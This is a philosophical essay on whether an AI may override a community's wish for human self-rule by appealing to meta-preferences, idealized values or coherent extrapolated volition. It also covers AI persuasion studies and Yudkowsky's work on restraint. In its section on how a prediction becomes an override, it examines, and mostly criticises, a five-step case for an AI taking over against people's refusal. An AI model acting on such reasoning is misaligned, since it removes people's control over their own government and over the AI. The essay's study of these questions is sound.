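Martin wants human rule and also wishes he were less moved by pride. Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, has proposed a way to combine such attitudes. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises it, the AI first collects simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", along with the picture of the world the person had in mind at the time. It sorts them into levels, with preferences about preferences above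 preferences about the world, and combines them from the top down. After each level, it updates the method it will use on the next. The result is a single utility function that scores every possible course of history.

Suppose Martin would accept a loss of up to 25 units a year to keep human rule. His wish to be less proud is a higher-level wish, so the AI applies it first, reducing the weight of his wish for human rule. If the reduction is 10%, human rule is still worth 22.5 units to him, which is more than the actual loss of 20. If the reduction is 40%, human rule is worth only 15, and as far as Martin is concerned, the AI should take over. There may be nothing in Martin's mind that determines which figure is right. Armstrong accepts that some choices in his scheme are arbitrary, because he is aiming for an adequate result and doubts that an ideal one exists.

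A deeper objection is that meta-preferences may not deserve this authority. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns that people often recommend ways of reasoning about their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI adopted them. The philosopher Gary Watson similarly argued against Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) that desires about desires are still only desires, so it is unclear why they should represent the whole person.

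In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and he is ashamed of his reluctance to turn Jim in. An AI that let Huck's meta-preferences override his other preferences would help him turn Jim in. Some of the 550 may be a bit like Huck. A woman who grew up hearing that people like her should leave decisions to their betters may be ashamed of wanting to govern, and that shame could have a worse origin than the pride behind her wish.

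Armstrong would give ordinary preferences more weight when someone's meta-preferences seem terrible. This gives the right result for Huck, but someone else has to decide that his meta-preferences are terrible. Asking people what they endorse was supposed to let designers avoid making that kind of judgement.

### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

The closest experiments are about gambling. Economists have long argued about whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice are making mistakes, and some have tried to find out by asking those people.

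The statistician Leonard Savage was an early subject. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount, Savage broke a rule of his own theory when he first faced a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and then convinced himself that he had made an error. The puzzle consists of two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
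- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This combination violates Savage's rule that something you would get either way shouldn't affect your decision, because the first choice is just the second with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both options. Allais thought the combination was reasonable, since certainty can be worth accepting a lower average payoff for.

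In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and asked them to choose again. Most of them broke Savage's rule even after seeing these arguments. Slovic and Tversky then had other people rate the arguments before choosing. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher but mostly chose as Savage's rule requires. So people may approve of one principle and act on another even just after considering both.

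Those choices were hypothetical and the sample was tiny. Economists have since repeated the main test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken Savage's rule, 32 followed it after reading his argument. Of the 87 who had followed the rule, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The proportion breaking the rule stayed at about 41%, although 65 people had switched. Many people will apparently change their minds after reading one good argument against the choice they just made.

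Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got results more favorable to Savage. Their experiment with 110 people, mostly students, had three stages:

1. People decided whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One rule was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C.
2. They chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they tempt people to break the rules.
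3. They saw each conflict between a rule they wanted and the choices they had made. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

About 85% of people wanted each rule, but wanting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. People's choices conflicted with a rule they wanted in 468 cases. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

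To check whether people were simply obeying whatever rule was in front of them, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each rule, such as preferring C to A in the example above. Only about 10% of people wanted these absurd rules. When those people resolved a conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the sensible rules. The gap suggests that many people saw their choices as mistakes. But 36% is still high for an absurd rule, and the people who changed their choices to fit one were presumably not discovering what they had wanted all along.

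Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested one of the rules online with 500 people. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. So changing a choice to fit a principle is not necessarily a sign of careful thought.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data and found that people revised their choices more readily to fit a sensible rule than to fit its reverse in only two of the six cases. They then tested one of those two cases on 451 new people. On average, people corrected 21% of the choices that broke the sensible rule and 7% of those that broke its reverse. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original experiment. More worryingly, 51% of the new participants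 had said at the start that they wanted the absurd rule, so a single "yes" in an online survey is poor evidence that someone endorses what they said yes to.

Researchers often treat the revised choice as the better guide to what a person wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck do so because people have more information the second time, and Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the first choices "untutored". But the revised choice also depends on how researchers set up the revision. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better by comparison, so they left the absurd rules out. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could easily see what they might regret, and let everyone review all their choices whether or not any conflict had arisen. Among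 the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

None of these people learned that a wish of theirs came from pride, and a choice between small lotteries matters much less than who governs. But the experiments show that people sometimes disown their choices when they see them in a new light, and that the number who do depends heavily on how the researchers ask them to reconsider.

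### A procedure for asking again

In the community of 1,000, the investigators could proceed as follows:

1. Tell everyone what the investigation found and what human rule costs.
2. Present the best case against the explanation, and against treating it as a reason to change one's mind.
3. Allow time for people to think and to talk to each other.
4. Ask everyone the original question again, in the original words.
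5. Record who changed, in which direction, and what they had heard.

Telling people where their wish comes from can easily steer their answer. "Now that you know it is only pride, do you still want human rule?" encourages them to drop the wish, while "Are you proud enough to govern yourselves?" encourages them to keep it. *Constructive Alignment* cites the classic finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. The investigators could test for this effect by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. If half of one group drops the wish and only a tenth of another does, the answers depend heavily on the wording and are weak evidence about the wish itself.

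The case against the explanation should include the point that a wish with a bad origin isn't necessarily mistaken. It should also cover the motives of the 350 who want the AI to decide. If the investigators explain away just the wish of the 550, only that side has to defend its motives. Herweg and colleagues avoided a similar imbalance by letting everyone reconsider.

If the AI would indeed do better, the community loses 10 units by waiting six months. Humans stay in charge during that time, which suits anyone with status quo bias. People may also become more attached to an answer because they have given it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Keeping the first answers secret would at least spare people from having to defend them in public.

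Asking again can also lead to a regress. Clara says that she endorses her pride, but a proud person would say that. The investigators could ask whether she endorses her endorsement, and then whether pride is behind that answer too. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, so that questions about higher levels no longer mattered. A more practical rule is to stop once new information about Clara's motives no longer changes her answer. This rule would never expose pride that shapes her answers at every level. But if Clara has heard everything the investigators know and still isn't ashamed, the only standard she seems to have failed to meet is theirs.

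The record matters because totals can hide how many people changed their minds. Suppose 120 of the 550 switch to AI rule and 40 of the 350 switch the other way. Human rule now leads by 470 to 430, a loss of only 80 supporters, although 160 people have switched. Some of the 120 may have switched because of the 20 units rather than the pride. If many of them change back a month later, we can't put much confidence in either of their answers.

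Some people will give no clear answer. Over a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment stayed unresolved, perhaps partly because people got tired. Martin may likewise say he is ashamed of his pride and then vote for human rule anyway. Designers need to decide how to treat people like him before they know how many there are, or they will be tempted to choose whichever default gives the result they want.

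### Endorsement obtained by an AI

An AI could hold 1,000 separate conversations to tell people where their wish came from and answer every question, but it could also talk them into keeping or dropping the wish. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties.

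In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate, which is a problem for a procedure that depends on giving people the relevant facts. Current models are considerably more capable than the ones tested.

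Ignoring every opinion that changed during a conversation with an AI would be too strict. People also change their minds after talking to friends, and the AI may have told them something true and important. It is better to ask whether the AI could just as easily have persuaded them of the opposite. To test this, the community could have one AI argue for human rule with 50 randomly chosen people and an equally capable AI argue against it with another 50. If each group ends up agreeing with its own AI, the answers mostly reflect the AIs' persuasion. If people like Clara give the same answer in both groups, that answer is probably their own.

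*Constructive Alignment* proposes that changes in people's values should be both endorsed on reflection and bounded against manipulation. Designers need both conditions because a skilled manipulator can also produce the endorsement. A cautious community might have humans present the findings from a text that both camps had checked, and let the AI answer only factual questions. This would be slower, but an AI that takes over if people change their minds is badly placed to ask them whether they have.

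## Acting on idealized values instead of actual wishes

Clara has heard about the origins and downsides of her wish for human rule, and she still stands by it. An AI designed to act on idealized values might take over anyway, on the grounds that a wiser Clara would have given up the wish.

Examples from history make this approach seem more reasonable. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a scenario in which the ancient Greeks program a very powerful AI with their own values, such as a glorious death in combat. We would want them to have given the AI some way to outgrow those values. Yudkowsky points out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans from 1800, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI that served only the values those people endorsed could have preserved their mistakes. The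 wish for human authorship may one day look just as backward.

### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers developed the idea of idealized values mainly to explain what is good for a person. According to full-information theories, a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her options. One version is Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which keeps the desires that survive vivid exposure to the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the approach partly to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options is the one preferred by someone fully acquainted with both.

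The simplest version gives odd results. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses the example of someone who wants to go to a movie. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know them. In 1986, Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a person would want her actual self to want if she were "fully and vividly informed" and made no errors of reasoning.

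The difference matters for the wish to author the future. A perfectly wise Clara might have nothing to learn from governing and happily leave it to the AI. But she might also advise the actual Clara to keep governing, because people become wiser by making decisions and living with the results. An AI that copied the wise Clara's preference would miss her advice.

It is doubtful that anyone could be in a position to give such advice. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four objections from Sobel's earlier work:

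- A person's outlook changes over time. The fully informed Clara of 30 and the fully informed Clara of 60 may disagree, and the theory doesn't say which of them to follow.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. Sobel considers giving her amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. The Clara who remembers every life may then see them very differently from the Claras who lived them.
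- The amnesia and the returning memories might drive her insane.
- Having known such perfection, she might conclude that her ordinary self is so limited that she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that appreciating some lives takes a personality that prevents a person from appreciating other lives. There may therefore be no single version of Clara who can appreciate them all.

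*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that an AI doesn't have to define what is good for Clara, only estimate it well enough. It could simulate many versions of her, starting from different ages and following different paths, and let them vote and trade with each other in a kind of parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI could then handle disagreement between the versions without giving any of them amnesia. But the members might still decide that the actual Clara would be better off dead.

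The parliament's vote also depends heavily on which simulated Claras are chosen as members. They would probably vote for AI rule if most of them had spent decades under it, but probably not if most had spent decades in the assembly.

### Why idealize at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why someone who thinks a person's good depends on her own desires should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there is no independent truth that improved desires could track better. Enoch suspects that people who idealize desires are relying on such a truth without admitting it.

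The suspicion seems fair in Clara's case. Designers who are sure that 100 units are better for her than 80, whatever she wants, should defend that claim openly, because attributing it to an imaginary wiser Clara adds no support.

Sobel answers that idealization has another purpose, to give a person an accurate understanding of what she is choosing. Testers trying to find someone's favorite ice cream might have her cleanse her palate between flavors and change the order in which she tries them, and they don't need to know the right answer in advance to do this. Sobel adds that someone trying to rig the theory toward a particular answer would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch was not persuaded and continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

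Sobel's answer is convincing, but it supports much less idealization than an override would need. It justifies showing Clara what life would be like under each government, including the better clinics and the experience of having no say, but not changing what she cares about once she understands.

A debunker could reply that pride distorts Clara's preferences, as toothpaste distorts the taste of whatever follows it. This would be true if pride made her misjudge what life under the AI would be like. If she judges that correctly and still minds not governing, her pride is part of what she values.

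### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's procedure goes further than full information. What he calls humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would agree in wanting under four conditions:

- We knew more. The AI corrects false beliefs, such as Fred's belief about which box contains the diamond.
- We thought faster. Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. This condition also covers thinking more intelligently.
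- We were more the people we wished we were. This condition removes Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred hopes to stop hating people.
- We had grown up farther together. People develop their values in each other's company, so the AI shouldn't imagine each of them making decisions alone in a padded cell.

These conditions affect the wish for human authorship differently. Clara already knows the figures of 100 and 80, so knowing more may not change her wish much. Thinking faster might help her find a flaw in her case for human rule, or a better argument for it. Martin is ashamed of his pride, so becoming more the person he wished he were would weaken his wish. The same condition might strengthen Clara's, because she thinks people ought to be proud. The effect of growing up together is the hardest to predict, because after a few centuries of conversation the 350 might have converted the 550,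 or the other way round.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be doubtful. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance result once someone explained it, you would need long education and argument before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and you would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

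When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He also wants distance to count more heavily against "do this" than against "don't do that". Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is not a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying it.

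Under this rule, an AI would need very strong grounds to make itself the government. But a clever designer could describe the same override as a warning: "Don't go on governing yourselves, because you will regret it."

It is also unclear how much of this Yudkowsky would have kept. He added to his May 2004 essay that it had become dreadfully obsolete within two days. He had confused a method for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live. He thought his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts belonged to the description and might not appear in the AI's initial design. Arbital's later account recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and advises against trying it with a first AI.

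### How a prediction could become an override

An argument for taking over could go like this:

1. The AI has an accurate model of how Clara makes decisions.
2. It improves the model in ways that bring its choices closer to what Clara really wants.
3. The improved Clara chooses AI rule.
4. The improved Clara would also want the AI to take over now, despite the actual Clara's refusal.
5. The AI may therefore act as if the actual Clara had agreed.

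Each step can fail. To model Clara accurately, the AI has to separate what she values from what she believes. The discussion accompanying *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes how this might work for someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. The AI replaces his beliefs with its own, reruns his decision, and finds that he would choose water. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI cannot separate values from beliefs using behaviour alone, so it may discard Clara's love of self-government along with her mistakes.

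Clara may not consider these changes improvements. If the designers reduce her pride because they find it unattractive, they will learn what their ideal citizen would want. Arbital concedes that greater self-control "raises further questions" about which parts of a person should control the others.

Clara might not choose AI rule even without her pride. Pride may only have got her interested in self-government, which she now values for the company and the debates.

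Someone who would choose AI rule if she were wiser might still not want the AI to impose it. A wiser smoker would quit, but he might still object to his sister throwing away his cigarettes. Likewise, a wiser Clara might vote for the AI and be furious if it took power before she had voted. The AI has to predict what she would think of being overridden, which it can't infer just from which government she would prefer.

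Finally, a correct prediction that someone would agree is not the same as her agreement. If a patient is awake, a surgeon still has to ask for consent, even when certain that the patient would give it. Arbital also lists ways of helping that miss the point, including giving pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian because it would taste best to him. An AI that gave Clara 20 extra units in place of self-government might make the same mistake.

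If designers are 90% sure of each of the five steps, given that the earlier ones hold, they should be only 59% sure of the conclusion.

It is also unclear why the AI doesn't just explain its reasoning to Clara. If her extrapolated view is only a short distance from her present one, she will readily agree, and the AI won't need to override her. An override matters only if she would still refuse after an ordinary explanation. In that case, by Yudkowsky's definition, her extrapolated view is at least a medium distance from her present one, and predicting it takes more guesswork about how she would develop.

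Emergencies are an exception, since there may be no time to explain the danger to someone about to drink a glass of bleach. But the community of 1,000 is not in an emergency. It votes every year and loses 20 units by waiting.

### Why Yudkowsky treats an AI differently

Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between humans is that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. By the same rule, he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. But the rule rests on human failings, and a well-built AI might predict people much better and have no urge to interfere.

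He treats an AI differently because its obedience could kill Fred. That danger justifies special care with wishes that could be fatal, but it doesn't show that an AI may ignore a refusal whenever it predicts that a wiser person would have said yes.

The reasons for distrusting humans may also apply indirectly, because humans decide what "wiser" means when they build the AI. A designer who thinks pride is childish can write that opinion into the extrapolation, where it will be harder to notice than in a politician's speech. Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously. He thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the outcome. That might prevent a catastrophe, but the judge's approval wouldn't mean that Clara had approved.

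More troublingly, Yudkowsky guesses that a CEV would hurt humanity if it argued with people or even displayed its reasoning, since people should work out their own philosophies. So Clara might never hear why she was overruled. Yudkowsky also says that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. This leaves Clara free to disagree, but if the AI has already taken over, her disagreement won't affect who governs. This is less alarming because Yudkowsky expected the AI to intervene sparingly.

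### Whether idealization has a definite answer

Some critics doubt that even a perfect predictor could discover what an idealized person would want, because there may be no fact to discover. They argue that idealization is indeterminate, circular and passive.

A person's idealized values are indeterminate because what people come to value can depend on the order in which they learn things. Clara might read about the famines that human governments have caused and then serve in the assembly, or she might serve first and read the same history knowing how hard the job is. She would have the same information either way but could reach different conclusions. More facts also might not resolve her conflict between self-government and health. And a mind that held all the relevant information would be so unlike Clara that its idea of a good world might make no sense to her.

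Defenders can hope that the plausible versions of Clara mostly agree. If nearly all of them accepted AI rule, it would matter little that nobody had defined the ideal one. Arbital takes this approach to differences between people. Its AI would act where almost everyone agrees, for example by stopping anything from turning humans into paperclips, and would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. Nobody knows whether idealized people would agree that widely about human authorship.

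The circularity appears when designers have to choose between procedures. They could ask Clara which one she trusts, but she may be undecided, and her opinions about procedures are no less fallible than her other opinions. They could ask which procedure an idealized Clara would trust, but to find out they would first have to choose a procedure for idealizing her. The idealized Clara's approval of the procedure that produced her isn't enough to justify it, because successful brainwashing also produces approval.

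Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem. He says you can't define wisdom by asking what a wiser person would call wise, because that already assumes a definition. He suggests asking how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then asking someone wise by that definition to improve it, while keeping track of the growing distance from your current self.

Clara may not have settled some of her values yet, and she may have to settle them by choosing. Idealization instead gives her the passive task of finding out what a hypothetical Clara wants and conforming to it. She could reject that hypothetical self even if every idealization procedure produced the same one, just as a man who learns that ideal conditions would make him cruel can take this as a reason to avoid those conditions.

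This objection is especially strong when idealization is used to replace the wish for authorship. Clara wants to make decisions herself. If an AI works out what she would have decided and does it, she gets that outcome without making the decision.

The best reply to all three complaints is to idealize in small steps, each approved by the person who took the last one. Clara could start with a good night's sleep, accurate figures and a few quiet weeks to think. The slightly improved Clara would then choose the next improvement, and so on. Clara's own choices direct the process, and no one has to trust a godlike stranger or specify the ideal procedure in advance.

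The reply works best for the early steps, when there are obvious problems to fix. After that, each new Clara has to decide what counts as an improvement, which was the original difficulty. Even the early steps can shift the balance between conflicting desires. The first Clara might also be appalled by the hundredth, even if every version approved of the next.

Whether small steps could justify an override also depends on who takes them. If the actual Clara takes them over several years, she may end up voting for the AI, which can then take over with her agreement. But if the AI simulates the steps in an afternoon, only the real Clara, who said no, could approve any of them.

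### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan also want AI to aim at something better than people's current preferences, but they appeal to human aspirations instead of extrapolation. They argue that aggregated preferences often reproduce failures that people themselves want to escape. People say they want accurate answers, for example, but reward AI systems for agreeing with them. For a more serious example, Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month. An AI that faithfully reflected local opinion would often endorse such discipline.

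Kazeev and Phan criticize coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because it still depends on what people would want. If idealized humanity approved of deceiving people for their own good, an AI following CEV would deceive them. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards, which include honesty, would forbid this even if idealized humanity approved.

Their argument doesn't necessarily count against the human wish to author the future, even though pride sounds like a flaw. Above the minimum standards, they allow for tradeoffs that no external benchmark can settle.

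Kazeev and Phan judge competence by outcomes, but they say that the user's goal determines which outcomes count and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate value tradeoff. Their example is educational advice, which could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. A community divided between self-government and another 20 units is divided about its goal, so their view doesn't make the 20 units a benchmark, and acting on the authorship wish would be a legitimate tradeoff.

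The wish to author the future may even be one of the aspirations they want to protect. They contrast what people say they value with what they do in the moment, such as watching videos late at night, and they list autonomy among the values people consistently report. The 550 say they want to govern themselves but are tempted to let a convenient machine do it. On this reasoning, an AI should be slow to treat people's daily reliance on it as proof that they want it in charge.

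The minimum standards also restrict how an AI could take over. Lawfulness seems to rule out even an open override wherever the law reserves these decisions for humans. Kazeev and Phan warn that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, but the AI would need some other reason to think the 550 were wrong, and these standards don't provide one.

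## Whether idealized values would tell an AI to hold back its help

An AI that served idealized values might also leave Clara alone. If well-informed people would still want to steer their own lives, an AI acting on their values has a reason to limit its help, even where it would do better than they would. Yudkowsky's example of an AI without such limits is the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty.

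The argument for restraint rests on three claims: people would still want to steer the future after their values were idealized, they would want to actually steer it and not just feel that they do, and strong enough help can take that control away from them. If all three are true, an AI that helped people as much as it could would fail to give them what they would want. Nobody knows whether the first claim is true, but the other two are easier to examine.

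Yudkowsky defends both in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He compares wanting to steer with wanting a love affair with a real person. Someone whose lover is secretly a puppet doesn't have what he wanted, even if he never finds out. Yudkowsky also describes two ways help from a much stronger agent can go wrong. It can break the link between people's choices and what happens to them, or people can come to rely on it so much that they stop trying, like some heirs to a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. An AI could try to keep people motivated by pretending that no help would come, but people can also want not to be fooled.

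### A gift of $250 and a gift of $1,000,000

Yudkowsky illustrates the broken link with an AI that foresees that someone, here called Dana, will earn $999,750 without its help. The AI wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest as predicted. A different AI gives her $1,000,000 outright and lets her earn what she likes, so she ends up with $1,999,750.

Judged only by the size of its gift, which is 4,000 times smaller, the AI that tops Dana up seems to interfere far less. The comparison looks different when we consider what each AI would have done if she had worked more or less.

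| Dana earns | Total with the top-up AI | Total with the flat-gift AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the top-up AI, Dana ends up with the same amount whatever she earns below $1,000,000, while with the flat-gift AI she ends up with an extra dollar for every dollar she earns. One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the example says the more generous AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less."

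The other speaker objects that the $250 is already in Dana's account and the AI has left. If she stops working now, she will have $250, so her fortune does depend on her. The first speaker replies that the AI predicted her decision before it chose the gift, and would have left her $1,000,000 if it had expected her to slack off. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box based on what it predicts you will choose. The speakers disagree because one holds the gift fixed while imagining Dana working less, and the other holds the AI's policy fixed. The policy matters more for designers because it is what they build.

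One reader of *Free to Optimize* would instead compare Dana's total with what she would have earned if the AI had not existed. By that standard, the top-up AI helped her by only $250. This is a sensible measure of help, but an AI can give someone very little and still make her efforts pointless. Another reader rightly points out that working for her fortune would give Dana a different life from receiving it in idleness. The top-up AI controls her wealth but not how she spends her days, so it frustrates her most if she was working to get richer.

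The top-up AI constrains Dana because it uses its prediction to cancel the effects of her choices. Prediction alone would not constrain her. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people do not automatically lose influence over their actions when something else knows what they will do, or even carries out the actions for them. If an AI predicted Dana's earnings but gave her nothing, her fortune would still be entirely up to her.

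### How to measure restraint

If this is right, the size of an AI's interventions is a poor measure of its restraint. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* imagines an AI that arranges for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 because the earlier sip is better by a billionth of a percent. Each nudge might be tiny, but the AI would be controlling everything. A system with no preferences about the world is at the opposite extreme. A better measure is how much outcomes vary with people's choices, once we include everything the AI would do in response.

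Suppose the assembly governs the community of 1,000 and an AI supplies extra benefits by other means, such as inventing medicines. In an ordinary year the assembly's decisions produce 80 units. One AI always adds 20, while another adds whatever brings the total to 100, so both give the same result in an ordinary year. If the assembly blunders and produces only 60 units, the community gets 80 with the fixed contribution and 100 with the top-up. Under the top-up, neither a blunder like this nor a modest success would change the total.

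Inspectors who looked only at ordinary years could not tell these AIs apart. They would have to find out what each AI would do in a bad year, perhaps by simulating one. Even what looks like a large flat gift could be a top-up. An AI that wanted Dana to have exactly $1,999,750 would also give her $1,000,000, but it would have given her more if she had been going to earn less.

A flat gift preserves the link between Dana's choices and her wealth, but she may see no point in working once she has $1,000,000.

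### Background rules instead of a caretaker

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI improve the rules people live by and then stop adjusting the results. He came to this idea through law. He used to think courts were silly to follow precedent, since later judges usually know more. Then he learned that precedent makes the law predictable, which lets people sign contracts and plan their lives. Gravity is useful in the same way. Its effects don't change to suit individuals, so people learn how it works and design airplanes accordingly rather than pray for an exception.

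In his essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky adds that the rules should be few, that people should be able to see how they work, and that anyone should be able to learn them all in a reasonable time. The rules would be more like laws of nature than regulations. He would like to replace, for example, the existing rule that people grow old, get weaker and die.

A rule for the community might be that the AI treats every known disease and never touches the budget. One reader of *Free to Optimize* similarly prefers that governments pay a fixed unemployment benefit rather than have an official decide case by case how much money would be good for each person.

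Another reader doubts that the rules could be simple. Rules that give people what they want, such as an end to accidental deaths, may be so complicated that only an intelligent system could apply them, and people might find that system harder to understand than a human ruler. Yudkowsky answers that people can predict a judge's decisions without understanding how the judge's brain works. He seems right about predictability, but an AI that prevents accidental deaths still has to decide whether a mountaineer's fall counts as an accident or as a risk she chose to take.

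### A higher standard for acting than for preventing

Yudkowsky set a higher standard for "do this" than for "don't do that", and how much higher depended partly on how many possible futures the AI would rule out. He required little agreement among extrapolated people for the AI to prevent one narrow set of outcomes, but much more for it to steer humanity into such a set. He also wanted disagreement to block action more easily than agreement could authorize it.

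This helps with the designer who describes a takeover as the warning "Don't go on governing yourselves." That warning rules out every future in which humans govern, even though it is worded as a request to stop something. An AI that counted futures and ignored the wording would hold the takeover to the higher standard. It would apply a much lower standard to preventing the assembly from releasing a plague, because the assembly could still make nearly every other decision.

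Yudkowsky's design also covers the case where extrapolated people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes. The system then replaces itself with something they would want, or shuts down in an orderly way. He expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people's actual decisions came to match what they would want on reflection. But the replacement or shutdown depends on the AI's extrapolation, so the 550 could not trigger it just by voting, although their present wishes would count for something.

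In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a benevolent superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it. The picture reflects his own strong individualism, but he says he must not program it into an AI, because programmers should not impose their personal values on one. An AI built to his design would therefore hold back only if the extrapolation favored restraint.

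### Suffering that restraint leaves in place

Letting a child die of a curable disease does not respect anyone's wish to steer the future. Yudkowsky seems to agree. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he says that when people need rescuing, you rescue them as fast as possible and then you are done. He thinks preventing suffering cannot give life a lasting meaning, because eventually there is nobody left to rescue. On this view, an AI's restraint mostly applies after the emergencies are over.

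That answer works well for disease and ageing, but less well for suffering that people cause by their own decisions. *The Solved World* argues that people form themselves through decisions, such as a bet on a career, that could fail in ways nobody else will fix. If the assembly cuts the clinic budget and patients suffer, an AI that makes up every loss is again topping the community up to 100.

The AI could instead top people up to a lower level. If it guaranteed Dana $20,000, she would have a safety net, and nearly all of her possible earnings would still make a difference to her. Designers would have to decide how high to set this floor. A high floor means that many decisions no longer matter, while a low one leaves more people to suffer from bad decisions, including those who voted against them.

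The AI's reason for holding back also matters. *Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) imagines a Daoist AI that values humans much as a nature lover values wild animals, and lets nature take its "sometimes painful course." One commenter on the post calls this attitude dangerous because it would give the AI almost unlimited license to manage people. An AI that holds back because people want to shape the future themselves does not have that license, and has no reason to refuse someone who freely asks for help with her own life.

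### Whether holding back is also a way of deciding

An AI that could take over but doesn't has still decided who governs. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that an AI built to weigh everyone's wishes would still act on its designer's own idea of what is good, and that many people would see building it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replies that, by that reasoning, one could call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, or call "I choose not to control you" a form of control.

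Hanson is right that the designers impose something, but an AI that leaves the assembly's results alone decides only who governs. The assembly still decides what the clinics get and whether the town builds a theatre, and decisions like these make up most of authorship. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) compares this kind of AI to physics, which governs every detail of people's lives without coercing them, and argues that one of a superintelligence's aims could be to avoid coercing people.

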